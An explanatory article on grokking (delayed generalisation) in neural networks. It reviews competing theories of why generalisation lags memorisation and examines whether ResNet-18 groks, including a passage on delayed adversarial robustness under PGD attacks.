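# Grokking in deep residual networks: whether ResNet-18 does it, and what tasks bring it out

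## What is grokking, and why ask about ResNet-18?

Grokking is a training pattern in which a neural network fits its training examples almost perfectly, does no better than guessing on new examples for a long time afterwards, and then comes to handle them well too. Some researchers call it "delayed generalisation", where generalisation means doing well on new examples. The word "grok" comes from a Robert Heinlein novel and means to understand something thoroughly. Researchers at OpenAI first described the pattern in 2022, in small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) that were learning tables of arithmetic. ResNet-18 is an 18-layer image classifier from 2015 that is still widely used in experiments. Researchers disagree about whether it groks, partly because they use the word for several kinds of delay.

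### The 2022 experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks could fill in the blanks in incomplete tables. The tables came mostly from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 60 + 50 equals 13, the remainder when 110 is divided by 97. Similarly, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The full table for division modulo 97 has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and they trained the network on a random half and tested it on the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4, and the network could learn a number's properties only from the equations in which it appeared.

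Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 optimisation steps, each of which adjusts the network's weights once. Test accuracy was then still near chance, or about 1% with 97 possible answers. It barely improved until about step 100,000, and it reached the level of the training accuracy only near step 1,000,000. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 50,000, more than fifty times as long as memorisation took, would have concluded that the network had only memorised the half of the table it was trained on.

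The network was small, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters. For this run, Power and colleagues raised the training budget to a million steps and switched off weight decay to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training, and they used it in most of their other experiments. The delay depended heavily on the training fraction, the share of the table that the network trains on. When the task was composing permutations of five objects and the network had 25–30% of the table, each 1% cut in the training data added 40–50% to the median time to generalise. The time to memorise stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training fractions the two accuracy curves tended to track each other, and for a few operations the networks never generalised, even with 95% of the table.

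Grokking is not guaranteed even in the settings where it is best known. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) called it "rare albeit striking". Google's PAIR research team describes it as "a contingent phenomenon" that disappears when model size, weight decay or the amount of data is not right. One ResNet run without delayed generalization is therefore weak evidence that the architecture cannot grok.

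### Measuring the delay

A training run's memorisation time is the first step at which training accuracy passes a fixed threshold, such as 99%. Its generalisation time is the first step at which test accuracy passes its own threshold. The grokking delay is generalisation time minus memorisation time, although their ratio is often more informative when they differ by orders of magnitude.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, write such times formally. For a quantity S that changes during training and a threshold δ,

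T_δ(S) = inf { t ≥ 0 : S(t) ≥ δ },

which is the earliest time at which S reaches δ, and infinity if it never does. The infinite case is worth keeping in view. A network that never generalises and a network that generalises at once both fail to grok, for opposite reasons. Liu and colleagues have names for these outcomes. In "comprehension" a network learns the training and test examples without a marked delay, in "grokking" the test examples come late, in "memorisation" they never come, and in "confusion" the network fails even on the training set.

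The test-set threshold for success varies from paper to paper. For example, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) both measured grokking delays on modular arithmetic, but used different thresholds.

| Source | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | 99% | 99% |
| Liu and colleagues | 90% | 90% |
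| Kataria | 99% | 95% |
| Song and Ye | 99% | 98% |

These choices affect the results. Song and Ye settled on 98% because in some runs test accuracy stayed just above that level for many epochs (passes through the training data) before matching training accuracy, and they did not want to count a slow last percentage point as grokking. They also required a positive delay in all ten runs of a given model, each from a different random start. By that standard, many of their smaller transformers did not grok but generalised immediately, including some with more than enough capacity to memorise the data.

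Kataria counts grokking more generously. Of 356 completed runs, 297 "grokked", meaning that test accuracy passed 95% within 150,000 steps. The delay in those runs ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000. When Kataria examined 20 configurations more closely, only 14 had a meaningful delay. A figure such as "83% of runs grokked" can therefore include many runs that look ordinary.

Thresholds also don't account for test accuracy at the point when memorisation is complete, which matters a great deal for image classifiers. Suppose a network has 80% test accuracy when its training accuracy reaches 99%, and then slowly rises to 95% test accuracy over a very long run. Its measured grokking delay is large, yet most of the generalisation came before the delay began. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher, 2026) excludes this case in its definition of grokking, under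 which test accuracy "stagnates near chance" while training accuracy is very high. Its rule for detecting grokking is looser and requires only a lasting gap between the two accuracies followed by a sustained rise.

A clear case of grokking must meet the stricter definition. Training accuracy is nearly perfect while test accuracy stays near chance for several times as long as the network took to memorise the training data, and test accuracy then rises to a high level. Chance is about 1% for arithmetic modulo 97, 10% for a ten-class image set, and 0.1% for a thousand classes.

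The timing should also come from the training process itself. In their long runs, Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher switched on a procedure meant to trigger grokking at a randomly chosen epoch between 5,000 and 20,000, in a fully connected network and in LeNet, a small convolutional network. Grokking followed within 39 to 77 epochs on average. The late rise is interesting as an effect of the procedure, but the experimenters set the length of the plateau, so we can infer little from it about how long either network would have taken without the procedure.

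### Late changes in loss and in robustness

Accuracy is how often the network's top answer is correct. Training minimises the loss, which for classifiers is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer. Loss therefore depends on confidence as well as correctness, and it can fall substantially while accuracy stays the same.

Loss can fall sharply while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a network classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly, each with 99% confidence, and gives the correct class a probability of one in a million on the other five. The average loss is about 0.70, nearly all of it from the five errors. Later in training, the network still gets the same five wrong but gives the correct class a probability of 10% on each. The average loss is now about 0.12, so a plot of the loss shows a large late improvement even though accuracy is still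 95%.

Under some definitions, this example would count as grokking. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) formally defines grokking as a sudden fall in test loss after a long stagnation, although it also describes grokking in terms of accuracy. The choice of measure hardly matters for Power and colleagues' division run, because test loss rose until about step 100,000 before falling, and accuracy also improved late. In image classifiers, loss and accuracy can behave differently. Ziming Liu's 2026 blog post *Grokking in loss doesn't necessarily imply grokking in accuracy* describes a small network with the same eight-block layout as ResNet-18 but far fewer filters, which learned to classify 512 synthetic images of blurred blobs. At two of three noise levels, test loss fell clearly later than training loss, while accuracy showed at most a small delay. The run lasted only 100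 steps and the post mentions a remaining bug in the published code, so this is an illustration rather than strong evidence about ResNets.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, to make a classifier err. A network can be highly accurate on ordinary photographs but not robust, failing on almost all of their adversarial versions. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, asked whether a network that shows no delay on the ordinary test set might show one on other inputs. They made adversarial versions of the test images throughout training and found that accuracy on these can rise long after ordinary test accuracy has levelled off, including in a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation. They named this delayed robustness and classed it as a new form of grokking.

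The "always" in their title covers either delayed generalisation or delayed robustness. That is a much weaker claim than saying that every deep network spends a long period near chance on its test set. Delayed robustness is a real and interesting late change, but it occurs after the network has generalised in the usual sense, so the two kinds of delay should not share a name.

### What a ResNet-18 is

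*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), from Microsoft Research, introduced residual networks, or ResNets. ResNet-18 is the smallest of the five versions it describes for large photographs.

ResNet-18's main operation is convolution. A small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds the results, producing a map of where a certain pattern occurs. Because the weights stay the same, a filter that responds to an edge in one corner also responds to it in the middle. Later layers apply filters to the maps from earlier layers, so they respond to larger and more complex patterns.

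In ResNet-18 the first convolution applies 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, and a pooling step shrinks the resulting maps by keeping the largest value in each small window. Eight blocks follow, each with two convolutional layers of 3 × 3 filters. The blocks come in pairs with 64, 128, 256 and 512 filters per layer, and the maps shrink from 56 × 56 to 7 × 7. Average pooling reduces each of the last 512 maps to its mean, and a final layer turns these means into a score for every class. The first convolution, the sixteen in the blocks and the final layer make eighteen layers. These sizes imply roughly 11.5 million weights, nearly thirty times as many as in Power and colleagues' transformer.

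Each block has a skip connection, a path that carries the block's input around its two layers and adds it to their output. If x is the input and F(x) is what the two layers compute, the block produces

y = F(x) + x.

The layers thus learn a correction to their input. If a block would do best to leave its input unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero. He and colleagues wanted this because very deep networks without skip connections were harder to train. Their plain 34-layer network had a higher error than their plain 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). With skip connections, the 34-layer network had the lower error (25.0% against 27.9%). At 18 layers, skip connections barely changed final accuracy, though they sped up early training.

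Each convolution is followed by batch normalisation, which rescales the activations (the numbers passing through the network) to a standard mean and variance over the current batch of images. During training, the network's output for one image therefore depends slightly on the other images in the batch. Some grokking experiments remove these layers, so results reported for "ResNet-18" may come from a network that differs from the original in an important way.

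ResNet-18 was originally trained on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Much of the research on training behaviour instead uses CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 × 32 pixels. Kaiming He and colleagues built a separate, thinner family of ResNets for CIFAR-10, so a ResNet-18 trained on that data is an adaptation of the ImageNet design.

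Grokking first appeared in networks that, like ResNets, have skip connections. Power and colleagues used a standard transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) put a skip connection around each of the transformer's sub-layers, followed by normalisation that, unlike ResNet's, does not depend on the batch. Skip connections alone therefore cannot rule grokking out. The more promising differences from that early work are convolution, batch normalisation, depth, size and, above all, the task.

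### Why the answer matters

Power and colleagues proposed small arithmetic tables, such as modular division, as a low-compute testbed for theories of generalisation, especially for phenomena they believed to be "architecture-agnostic". They also noted that the separation between training and test performance was much more pronounced on these tables than on natural data. Bertolotti and Cazzola reviewed the large literature that followed and found several competing explanations and some inconsistent results.

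Most of that work stayed close to the original setting. Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) observed in *Deep Grokking* that nearly all studies of grokking used shallow networks, and warned that larger models can generalise very differently. If grokking needs a small network and an arithmetic table, even a correct explanation of it may be of little help in understanding the image classifiers and language models that people use. If it also happens in ordinary deep networks, people who follow the common practice of stopping a run once test accuracy stops improving could sometimes miss a much better network.

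ResNet-18 is a sensible network to test for grokking because it is deep by the standards of the grokking literature, uses the standard components of a modern image classifier, and needs little enough compute to train far beyond the usual stopping point. But most ResNets are trained on photographs, while most transformers that grok are trained on arithmetic. When a ResNet-18 shows no delay on CIFAR-10, it differs from the 2022 transformer in architecture, size and task, so we can't tell from that result alone which difference removed the delay.

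## What makes generalisation lag behind memorisation?

To tell which of these differences matters, we need to know what produces the delay in networks that do grok. After training accuracy reaches 100%, further steps still lower the loss by raising the probability the network assigns to the right answers, and weight decay, if used, keeps acting on the weights. The main explanations differ on which of these effects eventually produces good test accuracy and why it takes so long. In all of them, the network keeps changing during the plateau in test accuracy. Measurements support this by showing that internal representations improve before the jump.

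### Two circuits with different costs

Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), start from the idea that a network can contain two mechanisms, or circuits, for the same task. The memorising circuit stores the answers to the training examples, and the generalising circuit computes the rule. Earlier researchers had found that the generalising circuit for modular addition turns the inputs a and b into angles, adds them, and scores each candidate answer c with a sum of terms of the form cos(ω(a + b − c)). This sum is largest when c is correct, for every pair of numbers, including pairs outside the training set.

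Both circuits produce logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Larger logits for the right answers lower the loss, but they generally need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Grokking then happens in four steps:

1. The memorising circuit forms quickly. Training accuracy becomes perfect, and the weight norm is high.
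2. The generalising circuit grows more slowly, and at first it has little effect on test answers.
3. Because the generalising circuit gets the same logits from less weight norm, training can lower the total penalty by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit.
4. Once the generalising circuit's logits dominate on unseen examples, test accuracy rises sharply.

In one run, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, test loss began to fall at about step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

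The explanation requires the generalising circuit to be more efficient than the memorising one and slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, each with an adjustable strength. When the generalising table needed half the norm of the memorising one but started learning more slowly, test loss fell late. When they made the generalising table less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay. The simulation shows that these two conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks work this way.

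A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it needs extra norm to store each new example. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer for new examples, so it needs no extra norm. Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, whose full table has 12,769 entries. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed more norm to reach a given logit as the training set grew, while networks that had learned the rule did not.

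There should therefore be a critical training-set size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Below that size, the memorising circuit is more efficient and grokking should not happen. This reasoning led to two predictions about training near or below the critical size.

The first was "ungrokking". Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table and then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy fell to nearly zero on the removed pairs, which the networks had previously answered correctly. The drop occurred sharply below a certain size, which was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. The theory predicts this, because stronger weight decay penalises both circuits more without changing which one has the smaller penalty.

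The second was "semi-grokking", in which test accuracy rises late and only to a middling level because the circuits are closely matched. Out of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six ended this way, and one such run reached 83%. Another run, with 1,532 examples, stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs and then rose to 100%. The critical size depends on the network's starting weights as well as the task. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had already learned the full table kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000.

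These predictions are good evidence for the theory on modular arithmetic with weight decay. The theory's biggest limitation is that grokking also occurs without weight decay. Its authors acknowledge this and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits. The theory also assumes that there are no useful circuits between pure memorisation and the full rule. If a task has many partial rules that each work on some new examples, test accuracy should improve gradually.

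### From lazy to rich training

Grokking doesn't require a falling weight norm either. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weight norm rose. They proposed that the delay comes from a change in how the network learns.

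In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model around its starting point:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

Here w₀ stands for the starting weights, and ∇f(w₀, x) measures how strongly the output for input x responds to each weight. These responses serve as the network's features. In lazy training, the features stay nearly fixed and the network only learns how to combine them, while in rich training the features change substantially.

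The starting features determine how a lazy network treats new examples. Their effect is captured by a kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs:

K₀(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′).

If K₀(x, x′) is large, a training step on x also changes the output for x′. This helps when x and x′ have the same answer and hurts otherwise. In modular addition it often hurts, because an untrained network processes sums that share a number, such as 60 + 50 and 60 + 51, similarly even though their answers differ.

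Kumar and colleagues measure the match between the starting features and the task with the kernel-label alignment

yᵀK₀y / (‖K₀‖ ‖y‖²),

where y is the list of labels and ‖K₀‖ is the overall size of the table of kernel values. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) gives a simple way to picture a closely related measure. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the product of two labels is +1 for a pair from the same class and −1 otherwise. Alignment is high when the kernel has the same pattern, with large values within classes and negative values between them.

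To control how lazy the training is, Kumar and colleagues multiply the network's output by a factor α:

f̃(x) = α [f(w, x) − f(w₀, x)].

With a large α, a tiny movement of the weights changes the output enough to fit the training set, so the features hardly change at first. Dividing the learning rate by α² keeps the early speed of fitting about the same. On this view, large starting weights matter because they also make training lazy, which explains why other researchers could produce grokking by increasing the initialisation scale.

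Kumar and colleagues mathematically analysed a task in which the target is the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. With D input dimensions, a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn this, while a network that learns features can do so from roughly D. Delayed generalisation should appear between these two amounts. In their experiments, the network never generalised with 50 examples, generalised late with 120, and generalised without a delay with 500. This is a regression task, so the delay is in test loss. The experiment on addition modulo 23 shows a delay in accuracy too.

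They also varied the alignment while keeping α fixed. They took random inputs and built labels from the kernel's eigenvectors, which are the patterns of labels that the starting features can fit independently of one another, ordered from easiest to hardest. With the easiest pattern as the labels, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, test loss fell late, and with the 100th, the network never generalised from the data it had. A delay can therefore be produced on a chosen set of inputs by using labels that the starting features fit poorly but that the network can still learn.

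Unlike in circuit efficiency, weight decay here disturbs the balance of weight changes that keeps the features fixed, so it can push a network out of lazy training. In a one-layer transformer on modular addition, Kumar and colleagues found a long delay with α = 0.5 and a weight decay of 1. Raising weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and raising α to 1.4 brought it back. But training departed from the lazy approximation early, well before the network generalised. They concluded that the lazy-to-rich transition is sufficient for delayed generalisation but not necessary.

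### How long weight decay takes

When weight decay does drive the transition, a short calculation gives the rough length of the delay. Let η be the learning rate and λ the weight decay. In AdamW, the optimiser that most grokking experiments use, each step multiplies the weights by (1 − ηλ) and then adds a correction based on the gradient. If that correction is negligible after memorisation, the weight norm after t steps is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times what it was. To shrink it by a factor r therefore takes

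t = ln r / (−ln(1 − ηλ)) ≈ ln r / (ηλ) steps.

With a learning rate of η = 0.001 and weight decay of λ = 1, each step removes 0.1% of every weight. Shrinking the norm by a factor of 8 takes ln 8 / 0.001, or about 2,080 steps. With λ = 0.1 it would take about 20,800. The size of the reduction matters much less than λ, since shrinking the norm by a factor of 16 instead of 8 adds only about 690 steps at λ = 1.

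Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, developed this idea into a general law:

grokking delay = Θ( (1/γ) ln(V_mem / V_post) ).

V_mem and V_post are the squared weight norms at memorisation and after generalisation, γ is the rate at which training shrinks the squared norm, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". A norm ratio of 8 is a ratio of 64 in V, but pure weight decay also shrinks V twice as fast as the norm, by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step. The time is therefore ln 64 / 0.002, again about 2,080 steps.

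The paper tests the law mostly on one-layer transformers trained on half of the modular addition table. In ten runs modulo 97 with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, V fell from about 3,700 to about 300. Weight decay alone would take about 1,250 steps to shrink V that much, and the average delay was 1,000. The paper reports that AdamW shrinks V about 40% faster than weight decay would, at 0.0014 per step against 0.001. But V is a squared norm, so weight decay alone would shrink it at 0.002 per step. The fitted rate is therefore slower than weight decay alone, probably because the gradient pushes the weights back up.

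The calculation gives the right order of magnitude but doesn't explain much of the variation in the delay. If weight decay alone set the delay, raising the modulus from 53 to 127 would have cut it from about 1,680 steps to 1,000, but the measured delay fell from 2,086 to 585. Multiplication modulo 97 took 3,320 steps, compared with about 950 for addition, although the logarithm of the norm ratio was only about 20% larger, so something besides the norm gap must make multiplication slower.

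Weight decay also has to fall within a certain range. With λ between 0.1 and 1, all 40 runs grokked. With λ = 2, only three of ten did, after more than 40,000 steps, and with λ = 5 none did, because the weights never reached a high-norm memorising state. No run grokked with λ = 0.01 or less, but those runs may have been too short. They lasted only 15,000 steps, and at λ = 0.01 even shrinking the norm by a factor of 2.7 takes 100,000 steps.

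The optimiser matters too. With the same learning rate and λ = 1, plain stochastic gradient descent shrank the weights almost to zero before the network memorised anything. On another task, where the label depends on whether an odd number of three hidden bits are on, all 15 runs generalised without a delay and the weight norm rose. This fits a theorem in the paper that, with weight decay and under its other assumptions, a delay requires a higher norm at memorisation than after generalisation. The rising norm in Kumar and colleagues' runs does not contradict the theorem, because they used no weight decay.

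None of this proves that the falling norm causes generalisation. Members of the same group later tested that in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026). They measured the norm at which a small network normally groks, then trained copies while rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a fixed multiple of that value. The networks grokked at whatever norm they were held to, so no particular norm is essential. But the time to generalise grew exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling for each 10% increase. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back.

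This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but when a transformer includes normalisation layers, its total weight norm no longer sets the scale of its output, and the relationship changes. Batch normalisation similarly cancels any rescaling of the convolutional weights that feed into it, so the total weight norm may be a poor guide to when a standard ResNet-18 will generalise.

Kataria provides a broader check on the timing. If generalisation time followed 1/(ηλ) exactly, doubling either the learning rate or weight decay would halve it. Across the runs that reached the test threshold, all with small fully connected networks, it varied as η^−0.50 and λ^−0.64, so doubling weight decay cut the time by only about 36%. The training fraction had a much larger effect, with an exponent of −2.04, so doubling the training data cut the time about fourfold. These figures include the time to memorise,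 and the fitted formula leaves 27% of the variation unexplained. Still, they suggest that ln r/(ηλ) gives only a rough range of training steps. In the 14 closely examined runs with a meaningful delay, the norm at generalisation was typically 42% of the norm at memorisation, a much smaller drop than the factor of 8 in the example above.

### What researchers can prove

Most of these explanations combine experiments with approximate theory. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) gives a full proof for a much simpler model, ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights that acts as weight decay. The model outputs a sum of m fixed features multiplied by trainable weights, where m is larger than the number of training examples, n. An unknown set of weights generates the correct answers without noise. Gradient descent starts from random weights with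 variance ν².

Because there are more features than examples, the weights have two parts. One part affects the predictions on the training examples, and gradient descent corrects it quickly. The other part has no effect on those predictions, so the training data cannot correct it. It still affects predictions on new examples, adding random noise left over from the starting weights. Only weight decay removes this part, and it does so slowly, multiplying it by (1 − ηλ) at each step.

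Xu and colleagues prove that all three stages of this process occur: training error falls early, test error stays high long afterwards, and test error eventually becomes small. For Gaussian features, they bound the step t₁ after which training error stays below ε and the step t₂ at which test error first falls to ε:

t₁ ≤ n ln(14mν²/ε) / (2ημ)

t₂ ≥ ln((m − n)ν²/(8mε)) / (2.02ηλ).

The smallest positive eigenvalue of the data matrix, μ, sets the speed of the slowest part of the fitting. Weight decay appears only in the second bound. The standard experiment used n = 100, m = 1,000, ν² = 1, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01. For these values, μ is about 0.47 by a standard estimate for large random matrices. Training error should then fall below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, while test error should stay above 0.01 for at least 12,000.

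The bounds also show how to lengthen or remove the delay:

- Reducing weight decay lengthens it in proportion to 1/λ, without limit. Raising weight decay shortens it until the two errors fall at similar rates.
- Increasing the initialisation scale lengthens it, but only logarithmically. With sufficiently small starting weights, there is little noise to remove.
- In the experiments, using fewer examples lengthened the gap mainly by making the training set quicker to fit.
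- Adding features made little difference once there were many more features than examples.

Xu and colleagues found similar trends in a two-layer network trained to output zero for every input. The proof shows that delayed generalisation needs neither depth nor feature learning, but it is less informative about learning a difficult rule. In their standard experiment, a model that always predicts zero would have a test error of about 0.001, already below the threshold of 0.01, so generalising mostly means losing the noise from the starting weights. The result also concerns squared error, so it does not by itself imply a long period of near-chance test accuracy.

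In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) reaches a similar result for linear models trained with momentum, a technique that carries part of each step over into the next. If the share carried over is β, the delay scales as (1 − β)/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. At the common setting of β = 0.9, the delay is a tenth as long as it is without momentum. Predicting a run's delay therefore requires knowing the optimiser as well as the learning rate and weight decay.

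### Feature learning on the same timescale

Unlike ridge regression, which has fixed features, a network learning modular addition develops new ones. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) connects this feature learning to weight decay. The theory starts from the small errors that remain after a network has fitted its training set.

With squared loss, weight decay prevents an exact fit because it constantly pulls the outputs towards zero. The remaining error is largest for the parts of the task that the current features represent poorly. If a part has strength Λ in the kernel, the fraction of it that remains as error is

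Dλ / (Λ + Dλ),

where λ is weight decay in suitably normalised units and D describes how the output grows with the weights. D is 2 for a simple two-layer network, since doubling all its weights quadruples its output. With λ = 0.01, a part with strength 1 keeps an error of about 2%, while a part with strength 0.01 keeps an error of 67%. The classifier can still pick the right answer for every training example, because that only requires the correct output to be the largest.

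The remaining error then changes the features by strengthening the poorly represented parts of the kernel that are useful for the task, while weight decay weakens the whole kernel. If the strengthening outweighs the weakening, the scores of the correct answers on new examples gradually rise relative to those of the wrong ones. Many correct answers can become the highest-scoring at about the same time, so smooth growth inside the network can produce a sudden rise in test accuracy. The process takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). If weight decay is too strong, the useful parts never grow enough, and if it is stronger still, the network cannot fit the training set.

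Pracher and colleagues tested this by training 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate η and weight decay λ. The regions where networks memorised, grokked or failed to fit had the predicted shapes. Among networks that generalised, the step at which test accuracy first reached 10% scaled with 1/(ηλ). A one-block transformer behaved similarly. However, the researchers fitted the positions of the boundaries to the results, so the experiment tests the boundaries' shapes but not their positions.

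The spectral theory and the ridge regression proof give the same timing for different reasons. In ridge regression, weight decay removes noise while the features stay fixed, whereas in the spectral theory it leaves errors that improve the features. As Pracher and colleagues note, a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) is therefore not by itself evidence for feature learning. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to measure whether the kernel changes.

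The spectral theory comes close to providing the rigorous account of the lazy-to-rich transition that Xu and colleagues identified as missing. It is not yet a complete proof, because it links feature growth to generalisation through approximations, such as following one part of the task at a time. Its exact results also exclude networks with biases, normalisation layers or most skip connections, and ResNet-18 has all three.

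### A delay without weight decay

Gning and Dohmatob analyse a simple model in which a weak signal delays generalisation. Each example belongs to one of two classes. One "core" feature always reveals the class, but its size, ε, is very small. The other d features are random noise. In a limited training set, some of them happen to correlate with the labels, so the model can use them to fit many of the examples.

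The model multiplies the core feature by the product of two weights, u and v, and each noise feature by a single weight. The update to u is proportional to v, and the update to v is proportional to u, so the model learns the core feature slowly while both are small. Updates to the noise weights aren't scaled down this way. The model can therefore reach high training accuracy by using the noise features while test accuracy stays low. Test accuracy rises once the core feature outweighs the noise features in the model's predictions.

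The time to learn the core is on the order of 1/(εq), where q is the share of the labels' variation that the noise features cannot fit. When the number of noise features, d, is smaller than the number of examples, n, q is about 1 − d/n. The estimate has no weight decay term. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, it gives about 1,000 units of training time (steps multiplied by the learning rate). A signal ten times stronger would reduce this to about 100.

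Weight decay can even prevent generalisation here. It shrinks the core weights along with the noise weights, and the core's final contribution is 1 − λ/(εq), or zero if that is negative. In the example, λ = 0.001 is just enough to remove the core, so the model never generalises.

The number of noise features also affects generalisation. With 395 noise features for 400 examples, the noise weights settle very slowly, so test accuracy can stay low even after the model has largely learned the core feature. With more noise features than examples and no weight decay, the model can fit all the labels from noise, and test accuracy stays at about 50%.

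The model is artificial because the input already contains the useful feature, so the network does not have to discover it. It still shows that a large difference in learning speed alone can cause a delay. It also shows that the cause of a slow rise in test accuracy cannot be identified from the curve alone, since a weak signal, weight decay and a nearly saturated training set can all produce similar curves.

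### Shared conditions and remaining disagreements

Despite their differences, the explanations point to four conditions for a long delay:

- The network can fit the training set quickly in a way that does not work on new examples. For grokking in the strict sense, test accuracy at that point must be near chance.
- The network can also reach a solution that generalises. The training set must be large enough for this, but small enough that the network can fit it without finding that solution.
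- The network moves towards the generalising solution much more slowly than it memorises.
- Some force keeps moving the weights after memorisation, and the run lasts long enough for it to work. If that force is weight decay, it must not be so strong that it prevents either memorisation or generalisation.

The main disagreements are about weight decay and the weight norm. Experiments without weight decay show that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is necessary in general. But both can still control the delay in runs that use weight decay, which include most of the well-known examples.

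| Account | What changes during the delay | Is weight decay needed? | Must the weight norm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues | A generalising circuit replaces a memorising one | Yes in the theory, though a similar force might replace it | Yes |
| Kumar and colleagues | The network starts to learn new features | No | No; it rose in their examples |
| Truong and colleagues (norm-separation law) | The weights shrink towards a low-norm solution | Yes | Yes |
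| Pracher and colleagues | Remaining errors strengthen useful features | Yes | Not specified |
| Xu and colleagues | Noise from the starting weights fades; features stay fixed | Yes | Yes |
| Gning and Dohmatob | The weight on a weak but reliable feature grows | No; too much prevents generalisation | No |

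## Has grokking been seen in a ResNet-18?

The best-known claim that ResNet-18 groks comes from Humayun and colleagues (ICML 2024). They trained ResNet-18s on photographs far past the usual stopping point and reported that grokking is widespread in practical settings, but what they saw in these networks was delayed robustness, not delayed generalisation. It is also doubtful how robust the networks became, because van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with stronger attacks in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) and found almost no robustness.

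### The 2024 experiment

Earlier researchers had found that robustness and ordinary accuracy can conflict, so Humayun and colleagues could not assume that long training would make a network more robust. For CIFAR-10 they used a pre-activation ResNet-18, which applies the nonlinearity before each convolution instead of after it. Its first blocks had 16 filters per layer, compared with 64 in the standard network. If the later blocks were thinner in the same proportion, the network had about 0.7 million weights, a sixteenth of the usual number. For Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, they used a standard ResNet-18 layout. They removed batch normalisation from both networks and trained them from ordinary starting weights, without weight decay, using Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight according to its recent gradients.

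They made the adversarial examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack. PGD first computes how the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly. It then moves every pixel value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats this several times. If a value ends up more than ε from the original, the attack pulls it back to that limit. In symbols, each step is

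x_{k+1} = Π_ε [ x_k + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_k, y)) ],

where x_k is the image after k steps, y is the correct label, L is the loss and Π_ε is the operation that enforces the limit. The limit ε is called the radius of the attack. A network's robust accuracy, also called adversarial accuracy, is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly afterwards.

Pixel values run from 0 to 1. Humayun and colleagues took ten steps of α = 0.0156, or about 4 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. They tried six radii from 0.03 to 0.20, or roughly 8 to 51 levels.

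On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy started to rise after about 10,000 training steps and nearly matched ordinary test accuracy after about 200,000. The ResNet-18 trained on Imagenette also became more robust to PGD attacks late in training, as did smaller convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

How late this is depends on the batch size, the number of images per step. The paper compares batches of 64 and 512 for this network. At those sizes, 10,000 steps is about 13 and 102 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, and 200,000 steps is 256 and 2,048 passes. So the rise began at a point that many ordinary training runs reach, but took much longer to finish.

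### Which accuracy was delayed

The ResNet-18 learned to classify new photographs early and could still do so as its robust accuracy rose. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set did not stay near chance for long, so its grokking delay was small or zero.

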